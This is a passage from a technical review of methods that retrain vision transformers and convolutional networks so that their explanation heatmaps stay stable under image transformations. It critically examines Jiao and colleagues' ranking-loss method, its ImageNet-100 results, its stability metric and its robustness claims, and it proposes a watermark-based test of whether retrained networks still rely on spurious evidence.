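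The program then transforms the photograph, for instance by mirroring it, and asks the network to select the corresponding regions in the same order. Let rᵢ* be the region required at step i, and let qᵢ(r) be the total score after revealing region r along with the regions required earlier. The ranking loss is the average of

max(0, qᵢ(r) − qᵢ(rᵢ*) + δ)

over all steps and all competing regions r. It is zero when the required region wins every comparison by at least the margin δ. A second loss,

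max(0, 0.7 − p + δ)

asks that the search could stop at the same point, where p is the consistency score with all the required regions revealed.

Here is an invented example with four regions and δ = 0.1. The search on the original photograph revealed B and then C, and these are the scores on the mirrored one:

| Step | Required region | Competing regions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: 1.50 | A: 1.20, C: 1.60, D: 0.90 | 0.20, from C |
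| 2 | C: 2.20 | A: 1.80, D: 2.15 | 0.05, from D |

The average over the five comparisons is 0.05. If B and C together give the class a probability of 0.65, the second loss is 0.15, and the total is 0.20. Training adds λ times this total to the ordinary classification loss.

The program applies the penalty only when the network classifies a photograph correctly and with high confidence, and the revealed regions cover a small enough part of it. This excludes evidence for wrong answers and searches that had to reveal most of the photograph. Photographs that don't meet these conditions contribute only the classification loss.

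Fine-tuning a ViT-B this way takes 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet on one GPU, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training. CGC takes equally long, but this method needs about 40% less memory because it does not differentiate a gradient.

### Results on ImageNet-100

Jiao and colleagues compared their method with GC and CGC on two vision transformers:

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
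|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, original | 93.60 | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B/16, GC | 91.94 | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
| ViT-B/16, CGC | 92.60 | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| ViT-B/16, Jiao and colleagues | 93.32 | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L/16, original | 92.18 | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L/16, Jiao and colleagues | 91.91 | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

Their method nearly doubled stability on ViT-B/16 and cost only 0.28 points of accuracy. GC and CGC did not raise stability at all.

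The comparison is somewhat unfair to GC and CGC. Jiao and colleagues had to adapt both to transformers, so they replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient-based method. They measured stability with LIMA, the search that only their own method trains on. They also trained GC and CGC with a learning rate four times as high as their own method's, which may partly explain why those two lost accuracy. Still, the result supports the main criticism of gradient penalties, since training a network to give consistent gradient maps did not make the regions LIMA found consistent.

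The LIMA search that supplied the training target also produced the insertion and deletion scores used as the test. As the search reveals one region after another, the program records the probability for the revealed regions and for the remainder. The scores are the areas under the two resulting curves.

The training also rewards nearly the same behaviour these tests measure. The second loss teaches the network to recognise a class from a few regions on a black background, which should raise the insertion score even if the network still uses the same evidence. But this alone would probably make the deletion score worse, because the network would also get better at recognising a photograph with a few regions missing. The deletion score improved instead, so the retrained network probably relies on a smaller part of the picture, though we can't tell from this whether it relies on the same part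 after a transformation.

### Is the evidence more stable?

The stability score should answer that question, but Jiao and colleagues computed it only for horizontal flips. Flips are an easy case because the ordinary training data for these networks also includes flipped photographs.

The score is the IoU of the regions found in the original and in the mirrored photograph, after moving one set back. If the two sets together cover more than two thirds of the picture, the program multiplies the IoU by the share that they leave uncovered. Smaller regions can therefore raise the score by themselves. Two unrelated regions that each cover a share a of the picture overlap by a² on average and together cover about 2a − a². Jiao and colleagues report that the average area fell from 55% to 31% on ViT-B/16:

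| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average area of the regions | 55% | 31% |
| IoU expected by chance | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Stability expected by chance | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Stability measured | 0.14 | 0.27 |

By this rough estimate, the margin over chance grew only from about 0.06 to 0.09, so most of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 could come from the smaller regions. The estimate is uncertain because the area varies between photographs and the reported area differs between tables. For what seems to be the same retrained ViT-B/16, the area is 31.04%, 37.03% and 24.48% in three different tables, which would put the margin after retraining between 0.04 and 0.13.

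Stability also depended heavily on the three scores that guide the search. Training with only the consistency and confidence scores lowered it to 0.05.

The benefit of retraining is less clear with a second heatmap method, Grad-ECLIP. On ViT-B/16, the region found by LIMA overlapped the annotated object in 89% of photographs after retraining, up from 82%. In a similar test with Grad-ECLIP, the result fell from 86.6% to 86.4%, and the share of the map inside the object's box rose by only one point. On ViT-L/16, both Grad-ECLIP scores improved, but CGC did slightly better. These tests measure location in unchanged photographs, and Jiao and colleagues do not report the stability of Grad-ECLIP maps.

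If the network really used the same evidence after a transformation, its predictions should become more robust as well. These are the changes in ImageNet accuracy for the two convolutional networks whose original accuracies appear in the section on ordinary classifiers, in percentage points:

| Network | Unchanged | Cropped | Rotated | Corners moved | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
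| ConvNeXt-B | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.82 |

The gains are small. ResNet-50 had lost 12.7 points under rotation, and the method recovered 0.7 of them. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on cropped and rotated photographs. The comparison also does not include versions of these two networks fine-tuned for the same length of time without the penalty.

Jiao and colleagues do include such a control for ViT-B. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 36.55% with ordinary fine-tuning, 38.78% with GC, 39.12% with CGC and 40.87% with their own method. This is their most encouraging result for robustness. But GC and CGC also improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and neither had made the evidence more stable in the ImageNet-100 test. Better accuracy therefore need not come from more stable evidence.

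The preprint is also unfinished. It cites a table for ViT-B's accuracy under shifts, rotations and scaling, but the table doesn't include those results. Two drafting notes remain, one to supply the missing numbers and another to check the name of a metric and insert it.

### Does retraining explain anything?

The main objection to all these methods is that retraining produces a different classifier. If a hospital wants to know why its software missed a tumour last month, a heatmap from a retrained version doesn't show why the original missed it. Similar accuracy doesn't help much, because equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on many images.

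Pillai and Pirsiavash change the model and leave the explanation method alone. They write that an unreasonable heatmap can come from a faulty explanation method or from a model that decides in an unwanted way. For example, if most training photographs of fish show someone holding the fish, the model may learn to look for hands, and a heatmap that marks the hands explains the model correctly.

For someone who is still choosing which classifier to use, this is a good reply. On the ring, suppose retraining replaces g with h(x) = 1.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which also gives 6 for the image (0, 3, 1, 0) and for its shifted copy. The table compares three heatmaps:

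| | Before the shift | After a shift of one |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| g, input times gradient | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 6) |
| g, rewritten in SITE's form | (0, 5.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 5.4, 0.6) |
| h, input times gradient | (0, 4.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 4.5, 1.5) |

The heatmap for h moves with the image and is faithful to h, because h uses both bright pixels wherever they are. The same heatmap would be wrong as an explanation of g. Retraining can therefore make both the evidence and the heatmap stable, but changing only the heatmap can't do this for g.

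A network can satisfy the penalty by consistently relying on bad evidence, such as a watermark, which moves with the photograph when the program mirrors it. The filter that Jiao and colleagues use may even favour such cases, because a watermark is a small region that supports a correct and confident prediction.

### Passing without changing the evidence

A network could also learn to avoid the penalty while its evidence still changes with the transformation. For example, the first two heatmaps in the table above both describe g, whose evidence changes with the shift, but only the first would incur a penalty.

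Something similar can happen with Grad-CAM in a deep network, because each cell of the last feature map can depend on most of the photograph, not just the part beneath it. The network could detect a watermark in the corner and record the result in the cell over the horse. Grad-CAM would then highlight the horse wherever it moved in the picture, even though the prediction depended on the watermark.

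The method of Jiao and colleagues is harder to satisfy in this way, because it penalises the network's outputs on partly covered photographs. If the horse alone must produce the label "horse", the network has to recognise the horse. But every picture in the search has large black areas, which a network can easily detect, so it could learn to use the horse in these pictures and still use the watermark in complete photographs. Neither LIMA nor insertion and deletion scores based on black patches would reveal this.

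A better test would use evidence that the researcher adds and can leave out without leaving a black patch. A researcher could add a watermark to every training photograph of a horse, train a classifier, and then retrain it with the penalty. The retrained network would then be tested on two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. If the probability of "horse" drops sharply without the watermark while the heatmap marks only the horse, the network still relies on the watermark even though it satisfies the penalty. Repeating the test with shifted and rotated copies would show whether this reliance changes with the transformation. Comparing the results with those of a network fine-tuned for equally long without the penalty would show how much of any improvement comes from the penalty.

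The closest published experiment is by Wang and Wang, who trained SITE on photographs of scenes with objects pasted into them. They trained one version to name the object and another to name the scene, so they knew which part of the picture should matter to each. SITE's heatmaps marked the expected part in the examples shown, including transformed ones, but Wang and Wang did not measure how removing that part affected the predictions.
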